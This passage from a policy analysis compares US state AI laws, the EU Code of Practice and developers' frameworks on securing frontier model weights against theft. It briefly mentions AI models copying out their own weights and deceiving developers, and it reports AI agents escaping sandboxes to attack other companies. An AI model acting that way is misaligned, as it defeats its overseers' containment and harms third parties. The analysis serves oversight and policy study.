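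The thresholds exempt some frontier developers from the framework requirement. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *California SB 53*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Illinois statute and New York's amended one use the same figures. A company with a very capable model, rich investors and few sales therefore does not need a framework. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the report need not cover security. An attacker might well find the least protected frontier model at such a company.

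The computing threshold will also become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and no duty would apply. As a partial remedy, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". These recommendations concern who is covered and do not address what a framework must contain.

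### Redactions, honest mistakes and fines

A developer may redact parts of its published framework if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Redaction is easiest to justify for weight security. The redacted passages presumably still bind the developer, because it must comply with the whole framework and not only the public version. But outsiders cannot tell what those passages require, and the section does not oblige the developer to give them to an official.

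SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both honest and reasonable in the circumstances.

This exception offers an indirect way to judge a developer's security against an outside measure. If a developer publicly claims that its weights are safe from organised criminals, and criminals steal them, a court may have to decide whether the claim was reasonable. It would then have to consider what tests the company had run and what a competent company would have known. This question does not arise if the developer makes no such claim. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

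The fines are small for companies of this size. California caps them at $1 million per violation. New York's amended law and Illinois's law cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, just enough to qualify as large, a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual sales. In each state, only the Attorney General can bring a case. A public finding that the company broke its own rules may matter more than the fine.

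### New York before and after its amendment

Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, a court would have considered a different question, namely whether a developer's protections were reasonable. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bill S6953-B, required a large developer to implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that, if successfully implemented, would "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage, caused in specified ways, such as with a biological weapon.

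The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill S8828, then repealed the 2025 text and adopted California's structure. A large frontier developer must now publish a framework that "describes in detail how" it "handles" ten topics, which match California's almost word for word, including the one on unreleased weights. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) refers to the "amended" RAISE Act. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

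| | Bill passed in 2025 (S6953-B) | Amendment of 2026 (S8828) |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | "Reasonable" protections, including against "sophisticated actors" | Detailed description of practices for unreleased weights |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Deployment of a dangerous model | Barred if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No bar based on risk |
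| Theft of weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Remedies | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the 2025 text, New York's Attorney General could have sued a developer whose protocol was too weak, without waiting for a theft. The court would have heard experts on what comparable companies did, what the measures cost and which attackers a developer of dangerous models should expect. It might have ruled that encryption and staff vetting were reasonable against criminals but insufficient against "sophisticated actors", a term the bill left undefined. It could then have ordered the company to improve its protocol. Other developers in the state would have learned something about the minimum required of them, and an international tribunal could have cited the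 ruling as evidence of what a careful state expects.

Under the amended text, a court can decide whether the description is detailed enough, whether the company did what it described and whether its public statements were true. It cannot hold that a practice was too weak if the company fully described and faithfully followed it. The repeal supports this reading because the legislature removed the word "reasonable" from the earlier text.

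New York's words "in detail" have some value, because a New York court could reject a framework that promised only "industry best practice", which a Californian court might accept as the description of an approach. "Handles" also suggests that the company must act on the topic. The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the detailed plans as a protection beyond California's. It also lists implementing cybersecurity to prevent model theft among developers' duties, which makes the duty sound firmer than it is, because the developer decides what that cybersecurity consists of.

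The 2025 text required a developer to implement a protocol before deployment, which included a company's own use of a model but excluded training and evaluation. A new developer could therefore have finished training its first frontier model, and lost the weights, before it needed a protocol. An earlier version printed by the New York State Senate, S6953-A, closed this gap by requiring a protocol before training began. It also required protocols to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Any benchmark has to meet similar tests of clear content and outside checking. The bill passed without either requirement.

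The amendment removed the standard of "reasonable" protection against "sophisticated actors", and there is a respectable case for doing so. A developer that sells the same model everywhere gains from a single set of duties. The standard might also have meant anything from ordinary corporate security to defences against a foreign intelligence service, and a developer that guessed wrong could have been fined $30 million for a repeat violation. The amendment's findings present transparency as a way to protect consumers while drawing on industry expertise. These are good reasons to define the standard more exactly, which the legislature could have done instead of removing it.

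### What New York's new office can add

New York's legislature left room for more content to return through rulemaking. The amended Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and section 1429 authorises that office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The section also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency, such as providing information after critical incidents, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

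On a broad reading, the office could define what "in detail" means for weight security. It might require each developer to disclose in its framework the kinds of attacker it plans for, which staff can copy weights, and how often outsiders test the defences. The Act's findings support this reading, since they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and state that not all developers provide consistent information. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, it would then have to defend its weights against the kinds of attacker it named.

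A rule that weights must withstand a particular attacker would be much harder to defend. It would not implement any existing provision, since the legislature repealed the one it might have implemented, and the examples in the second sentence all concern information. The office can probably make frameworks comparable but cannot set the level they must reach. Comparability would still help, because outsiders could see which developer had promised least. The Illinois statute contains no equivalent clause.

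### A theft that nobody has to report

All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. Under S8828, these include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". A developer therefore does not have to report the theft of a complete set of weights under this clause if nobody has yet been harmed. The other clauses cover harm from a catastrophe, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Of the four clauses, only the one on deception can apply before anyone is harmed.

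The 2025 text required a developer to report theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights within 72 hours if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the sponsor's announcement, gave the theft of a dangerous model as an example of what companies would have to disclose.

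Illinois uses the same death-or-injury wording as New York's amended Act, and both appear to be based on California's definition. PolicyRisk summarises the incidents California covers as certain deadly harms, loss of control, and deception outside testing. The clauses on loss of control and deception in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* match New York's except for the term "foundation model". A theft of model weights that causes no death or injury therefore seems to fall outside mandatory reporting in all three states.

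The reporting deadlines do not solve this problem. Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, and those in New York and Illinois have 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that has injured nobody is not a critical safety incident, so even an obviously dangerous one does not trigger the 24-hour deadline. The developer might not learn for months, if ever, that the attackers had used its stolen model.

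These statutes require a developer to tell the government about a theft only after someone has been hurt. For a duty of due diligence, this gap is more serious than the lack of a minimum security standard, because under *Corfu Channel* a state's responsibility can depend on what it knew and whom it warned. Section 1429 may let New York close the gap, because a duty to report thefts would plainly be an additional reporting requirement. The office could adopt one without deciding how good anyone's security should be.

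### The auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the ten topics and the word "approaches". It adds a yearly independent audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Law-firm summaries give different dates for the Illinois Act because its duties begin at different times. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, Latham & Watkins put the audit at 1 January 2028, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes two stages. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state to operate there. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire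 an auditor begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for the first audit report, so the public may not see one until well after January 2028.

The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

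The auditor measures "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which obliges the developer to write and follow a framework. The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. Any recommendations concern how the company can better ensure its compliance. If a company commits to little in its framework and meets those commitments, the auditor should report compliance. The auditor could add that the defences are poor, but the Act does not require an opinion on their quality.

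Cooley calls Illinois's yearly audit a step from transparency to verification, which is fair if verification means checking that a developer keeps its own promises. The 2025 draft of New York's S6953-A had already contained a similar audit. The requirements it covered included reasonable protection against sophisticated actors, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the security was good enough. New York's legislature dropped the audit before passing the bill and removed the reasonableness test a few months after enactment. Illinois's law includes a yearly audit but no reasonableness test.

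Officials also see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices may ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect its cybersecurity. New York's 2025 text had given officials access to the protocol itself, with only the redactions that federal law required. In Illinois, the company and its auditor could therefore know about a weakness in weight security that is redacted from the state's copy. The state could show a tribunal that it had required an audit, but it might struggle to show what the auditor found.

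### Federal preemption

Congress could override all three statutes, because under the Constitution a valid federal law preempts a conflicting state law. Some members of Congress have tried to restrict state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs either a new act of Congress or a court ruling that the state laws conflict with existing federal law or the Constitution.

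By July 2026 the pressure had not displaced any of the three state laws. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and they describe the state laws as a patchwork that developers must comply with. But the main duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun, so the laws may not yet have faced their hardest legal tests.

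Under the Illinois Act, a developer can also choose to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document designated by the state's emergency management agency. If it declares its intention to do so, it counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it follows the federal text. The agency must designate texts that meet the Act's conditions, which include equivalent or stricter incident reporting and audits, and the aim of reducing catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. None of the conditions mentions weights. New York's similar clause covers only incident reports.

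In international law, the United States is responsible for the acts of its state governments as well as those of the federal government. If weights leaked from a Californian developer, the federal government could cite SB 53 as part of its own due diligence. But it could not plead that Congress had left the subject to the states, since the *Alabama* arbitrators refused to accept gaps in domestic law as an excuse. If Congress displaced the state laws and put nothing in their place, a claimant could add that the country had removed protections that three state legislatures had thought necessary.

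## The EU Code of Practice: a self-chosen goal with a list of controls

The European Union's AI Act lets a court decide whether a developer's security was good enough, which none of the three US state laws now does. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. It applies to any company that places such a model on the European market, including a Californian developer that keeps its weights in Texas.

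A company could therefore keep every promise in its own framework and still breach Article 55. The article requires "adequate" protection, but the Act does not define the term. Most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code names security controls quite precisely but lets each developer decide, above a minimum, which attackers it will try to stop.

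### A binding duty and a voluntary code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the part that concerns weights. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter's duties. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models.

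Signing the Code is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may instead demonstrate compliance with the Act by another appropriate method. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the final version keeps that reservation. The Commission can therefore find a signatory's security inadequate.

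The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's August 2025 list included none of the large Chinese developers. Article 55 binds all these companies equally, but non-signatories have not promised to state which attackers they defend against, so the Commission would have to work that out from other evidence.

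CSET described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape global expectations. A tribunal could then measure due diligence against the chapter if both states in a dispute accepted it, as happened with the European Commission's reference document in *Pulp Mills*.

### The attackers a developer must name

Commitment 6 of the chapter requires a signatory to protect each model until it publishes the weights, which the Code calls parameters, or securely deletes them. The duty therefore clearly covers a commercial model for as long as the company keeps its weights private, which avoids the ambiguity of "unreleased" in California's law.

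Measure 6.1 requires the signatory to write a Security Goal specifying the threat actors its defences are intended to stop. The Goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". The measure introduces these three groups with the word "including", which the Code's glossary defines as marking a minimum, so a signatory cannot leave one out.

The glossary also describes the outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have obtained jobs, as well as an AI model that copies out its own weights. The definition also covers accidental leaks. Even the most modest Security Goal must therefore protect against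 both outsiders and insiders.

That minimum is low compared with the value of what it protects. The attackers in the definition would spend 1 to 2 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. A government that wanted a frontier model could rationally spend much more.

Above the minimum, the developer chooses which attackers its Goal covers. It must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, but the Code does not match particular capabilities to particular attackers. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in widely used software might leave foreign intelligence services out of its Goal because no private firm can reliably stop them. That would be a poor reading of Measure 6.1, since an "expected" attacker is one that is likely to attack, however hard it is to stop. But the company makes the first judgement, and the regulator has to show that it was wrong.

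### Twenty-five objectives and their controls

Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the Goal. Whatever the Goal, these must include the measures in Appendix 4, which lists 25 objectives and names at least one control for each.

| Group | Objectives | Example of an objective | Control named for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Prevent unauthorised network access | Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, separate guest networks |
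| Protection of the weights | 6 | Account for every stored copy | Secure registry of all devices and locations |
| Software and staff access | 4 | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation, checked at least every six months |
| Insiders | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate a running model |
| Assurance | 7 | Detect suspicious activity | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |

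The controls for protecting the weights cover the file from storage to use. The developer registers every copy, restricts access to the devices that hold the copies, and sets up an alert for when somebody copies the file to a device the company does not manage. It encrypts the file with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip. It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

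The Code also lists confidential computing to protect the decrypted weights while the model is running. This uses special hardware to isolate the data being processed from the rest of the machine. Finally, the developer limits physical access to its data centres and inspects them for unauthorised people and devices.

A developer may replace a named control with another that achieves the same objective. A developer whose servers are built differently, for instance, might keep its encryption keys in a separate security device instead of the chip. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to justify the change in its Model Report. The report must also describe the Security Goal and all the security measures, and explain how the measures meet the Goal. The developer normally gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, by the time it launches the model.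 The AI Office receives it without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

The wording of an objective affects how effective a substitute measure must be. Seven of the 25 objectives require the "prevention" of something, such as unauthorised access to stored weights. Another eight require only a "reduction of the risk", which almost any measure achieves to some degree, so for these eight the Security Goal is the more demanding test.

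The Code is much more prescriptive about controls than the American laws are. If the two companies with unencrypted weights in the Californian example had signed the Code, each would have to show the AI Office a measure other than encryption that prevents unauthorised access to stored weights, however vaguely it had drafted its own security standard.

### Where the list loosens

Five of the 25 controls apply only "as appropriate": encryption, confidential computing, outside security reviews, red-teaming (hired testers imitate attackers) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). The encryption clause is particularly awkward because it requires developers to ensure that weights are "always encrypted", but only "as appropriate". The objective behind outside reviews also applies only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, so a company confident in its own security team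 could conclude that it needs no outside reviewer.

The glossary limits this discretion by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under that definition, a company cannot justify leaving out encryption by its preference or budget alone. The AI Office could ask whether encryption was in fact necessary, an objective test like the one in the 2025 climate opinion.

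Measure 6.2 also lets a developer introduce the required measures in stages as its models become more capable. This is sensible early in training, when the weights are not worth stealing. But a developer learns much of what a model can do only by testing it, and the drafters noted in March 2025 that some security measures may take up to a year to implement. A developer that waits for alarming test results before it begins could protect a dangerous model for months with defences designed for a weaker one. Measure 6.1 guards against this by requiring the Goal to reflect expected capabilities, though this works only if the developer forecasts them well.

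Commitment 6 applies before launch, but a signatory has to send the AI Office a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. If a company uses its most capable model only internally, the AI Office may receive no report on how the company protects it.

### Two developers with the same controls

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models and have installed the same controls for all 25 objectives. A's Security Goal covers the ten-person criminal group and insiders, and A records that it expects no other attackers. B's Goal also covers the intelligence service of a large state. Such a service then bribes a technician at a firm that supplies servers to both companies, installs altered hardware and copies both sets of weights.

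As in California, the more ambitious company, B, is in the weaker legal position. B failed to stop an attacker it had named, so the AI Office has a fairly direct case that B's measures did not meet its Goal. A never undertook to stop the attacker that stole its weights, so to act against A, the AI Office would have to show that A should have expected a state to attack.

The difference is that there is a case against A. The AI Office had A's Goal when the model was launched and could have compared it with B's. B's document would be good evidence against A because it shows that a company with an equally capable model expected a state to attack. The AI Office could also have asked A to raise its Goal before the theft. If it had read both documents and done nothing, a state harmed by the theft could cite that inaction as a failure of due diligence in Europe.

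Two companies can also list identical controls but have different defences. Both might run background checks on staff with access to weights, but one might search a criminal database while the other interviews former employers. Appendix 4 requires the checks without specifying how thorough they must be. The company's Goal has to determine this, because a check that would catch a petty thief may not catch a trained agent.

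### Clauses that raise and lower the level

Under the chapter's opening recital, signatories will often need methods that match "at least the state of the art". A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers accept as the most effective at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront beyond best practice. If one company showed that confidential computing works for its largest models, the AI Office could expect more of other companies without a change to the Code.

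A developer could dispute this. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty, and this one contains the word "often". The chapter expressly requires state-of-the-art methods for testing models, but Measures 6.1 and 6.2 have no such requirement. In March 2025 the drafters included "state-of-the-art" in the security commitment but later removed it, which suggests that they left it out deliberately.

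The AI Office could reply that Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to keep its whole framework "at least state-of-the-art", and that the framework must describe the security measures for each level of risk. The argument would be easier to settle if the most advanced defences were public, but companies have good reasons to keep them secret. The AI Office is in the best position to learn what they are, since it receives the signatories' Model Reports.

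The Code also exempts a model from Commitment 6 entirely if it is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights, apparently because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. If the best downloadable models stay less than a year behind the leading closed ones, a frontier model will become exempt within about a year of launch, and a company whose models always trail the best public model will never be subject to the commitment.

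The Code does not explain how to decide whether one model is inferior to another. A model might trail a public one in general ability but be better at virology, which matters more if the concern is biological weapons. A cautious regulator would insist that the model be inferior in every dangerous capability, while a developer would prefer to compare average capability. The chapter requires comparisons on both general and risk-specific benchmarks for a developer to treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one, but it does not require them for this exemption.

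The exemption also applies regardless of how the weights became public. If thieves posted a leading developer's weights online, the exemption, read literally, would release every developer with a weaker model from Commitment 6. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still require some protection, though it would have to explain why a company should protect its model when anyone can already download a stronger one.

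### The level that the final text no longer names

The March 2025 draft would have required signatories to meet at least SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, or an equivalent. The final text dropped this requirement.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Required level | At least RAND's SL3 or equivalent | The developer's own Security Goal, with a minimum |
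| Stronger attackers | At least SL4 or equivalent if the developer reasonably foresees them | "Other expected threat actors" |
| Controls | Illustrative examples | Required, unless a substitute meets the same objective |
| General security standards | Measures must accord with them | Model Report describes how far measures align with them |
| Model weaker than a public one | No exemption | Exempt |

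The final text dropped the draft's SL3 label but kept the same attacker as the minimum to defend against. Its glossary describes ten professionals with a budget of €1 million, which is almost word for word RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop, with euros in place of dollars.

With the SL3 label, a regulator could have used RAND's recommended measures for that level to judge whether a company had reached it. The draft also named SL4 as the next step. Under the final text, which drops the label, the AI Office has to argue that a stronger attacker is "expected" and then work out what stopping that attacker would require.

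Because respondents had complained that the second draft was too prescriptive about security measures, the drafters set a fixed security level in the third and listed controls only as examples. In the final version they required the controls, while allowing substitutes, and let developers decide how far above the minimum level to go. The final version is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a registry or an encryption key more easily than a company's claim that it could withstand a particular attacker, but it gives less guidance on how much security is enough.

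In the statement accompanying the final text, the drafters did not explain the change. They may have been reluctant to tie a European code to levels that a private American organisation could revise. They could have avoided that problem by copying RAND's descriptions of stronger attackers into the glossary, as they did for the minimum.

The final text also has a narrower scope than the draft, which covered research insights, training data and training code as well as weights. Commitment 6 refers to models and their physical infrastructure, and the final text no longer lists storage on dedicated devices among the controls for weights.

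### Reporting a theft

The three American laws appear to let a developer keep a theft of weights secret until somebody is hurt. Measure 9.3 of the Code, by contrast, requires a signatory to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The measure gives the exfiltration of weights as an example, which according to the glossary includes copying by an unauthorised outsider.

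A developer might still argue that it need not report a theft that has caused no further harm. It could point out that the chapter gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and that the Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The AI Office could reply, more convincingly, that the five-day deadline for stolen weights would serve little purpose if the company could wait until the theft caused further harm. Early notice would give the Commission a chance to warn other governments. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice faulted Albania for failing to give such a warning.

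### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine for inadequate security is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

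In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models has applied since August. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, as Arab48 notes.

The first test came when AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. Just before the new powers began, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two signatories' sandboxes had failed to contain their agents, and Appendix 4 names sandboxes as the control against a model copying itself out, although these incidents were not thefts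 of weights.

In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch, including protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead links that figure to safety and security measures, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, the Rhein-Zeitung reported.

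These requests are legally binding, and a company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission may evaluate the model itself. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a spokesman also raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. The Commission was building its own secure test environments at the time. Tests of a model's abilities can help show which attackers would want it, but not whether the company's defences would keep them out.

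By early November all the companies had replied and the Commission was analysing their answers, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). On 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She described investigations only as a possible next step. The Commission's questions to the two companies were still the main enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* of 24 November (Uuk, 2026).

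The questions would help Europe in a dispute over due diligence, because states must seek the information they need to assess a danger. They also mean that the Commission could not claim not to know about a weakness that a company had described in its reply. The public accounts of the requests do not mention Security Goals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office has begun to compare these goals.

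## What developers' own security standards say and how they have been revised

Outsiders cannot read the Security Goals that companies report to the European AI Office, but most large Western developers also publish a frontier AI framework. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, listed twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None came from a Chinese company. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published the nearest Chinese equivalent in July 2025 as a proposal for developers in general. Several leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best-known models, so they have less to secure.

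### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

Some developers now publish one document on their own policies and another on legal compliance, which makes it harder to identify a single standard that a company has set itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is expressly voluntary. In a footnote, the company says it deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on security risk management. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), the new document explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

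The developer therefore decides both what to promise and which promises to put in the document it is legally required to follow. A Californian prosecutor would naturally start with that compliance document. A stricter promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be enforceable only indirectly, for instance if the company makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An international tribunal would have no reason to follow this division. It could treat the voluntary policy as evidence of what the company thought a dangerous model needed, and ask why the state had required less.

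### Five developers compared

The Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", a set of safeguards dating from May 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also from May 2025, describes the attackers those safeguards were designed to stop, so the table below combines the two versions. The other texts are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which Meta has since replaced, and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025).

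| Text | Attackers to be stopped | Attackers left out | Trigger for stronger security | Controls named | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 and July 2026 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state campaigns | State programmes that target the company; insiders who can reach the weights | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | ASL-3 controls, described in other publications | Review of risk reports, compulsory in some cases |
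| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders, then stronger attackers at higher levels | None expressly | A "critical capability level" | Examples, such as background checks and insider-risk teams | "Where required or appropriate" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Those in the company's own threat models | None expressly | High or Critical capability | Layered defences, minimal access, supply-chain checks | Independent security audits |
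| Meta, 2025 | Hackers in general | None expressly | High or critical risk | Access limited to a small team | Outside experts help to identify threats |
| xAI, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication | None for weight security | "Appropriate" standards, not specified | May share unredacted material with testers or governments |

The triggers for stronger security are easier to compare than the security itself. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same threshold, a model that gives significant help to people with only a basic technical background. An outsider could reasonably conclude that a model at OpenAI's High level would also need stronger protection at Anthropic, but could not tell which company would protect it better, because OpenAI lists kinds of controls without specifying which attackers they must stop.

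Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's standards can be compared more closely because both refer to RAND's security levels. Each company recommends roughly SL4 for a model that can do the work of its own AI researchers at comparable cost. They differ over a model that greatly speeds up AI progress without replacing the researchers. Google DeepMind recommends SL3, partly because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems and workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief. Anthropic puts "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as roughly doubling the rate of progress, in the same category as full automation and recommends SL4.

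Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that it adopts RAND's security goals and principles but not its list of concrete measures, noting that RAND offered the measures for information and not as a compliance regime. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 with quite different protections in place. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind uses its own level, Security Level 2+, which takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It writes that the measures "may include" teams that look for insider threats, red-teaming that imitates advanced hackers, and round-the-clock incident response, so none of these is a fixed requirement.

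xAI's promise is hard to use as a measure. Its framework describes "appropriate" standards sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor, a phrase that covers both a teenager with a grudge and a criminal company with a payroll. The minimum attacker in the EU Code, whose safety chapter xAI signed, supplies the definition that xAI's own text lacks.

At the critical level, Meta's 2025 text promised protection against hacking only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company can always argue that a costly defence is impracticable, and only the company has the accounts that would show whether this is true.

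### Anthropic's changing list of attackers

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. At AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), it promised security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". In October 2024 it rewrote the standard to be less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes. The new standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, although the 2023 version had promised to make theft expensive for states.

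The most criticised change came on 14 May 2025. The version in force since March had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 standard. The amendment widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and Anthropic (2026) describes it as a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as a person who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard thus stopped covering the employees best placed to copy the weights. Eight days after the change, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

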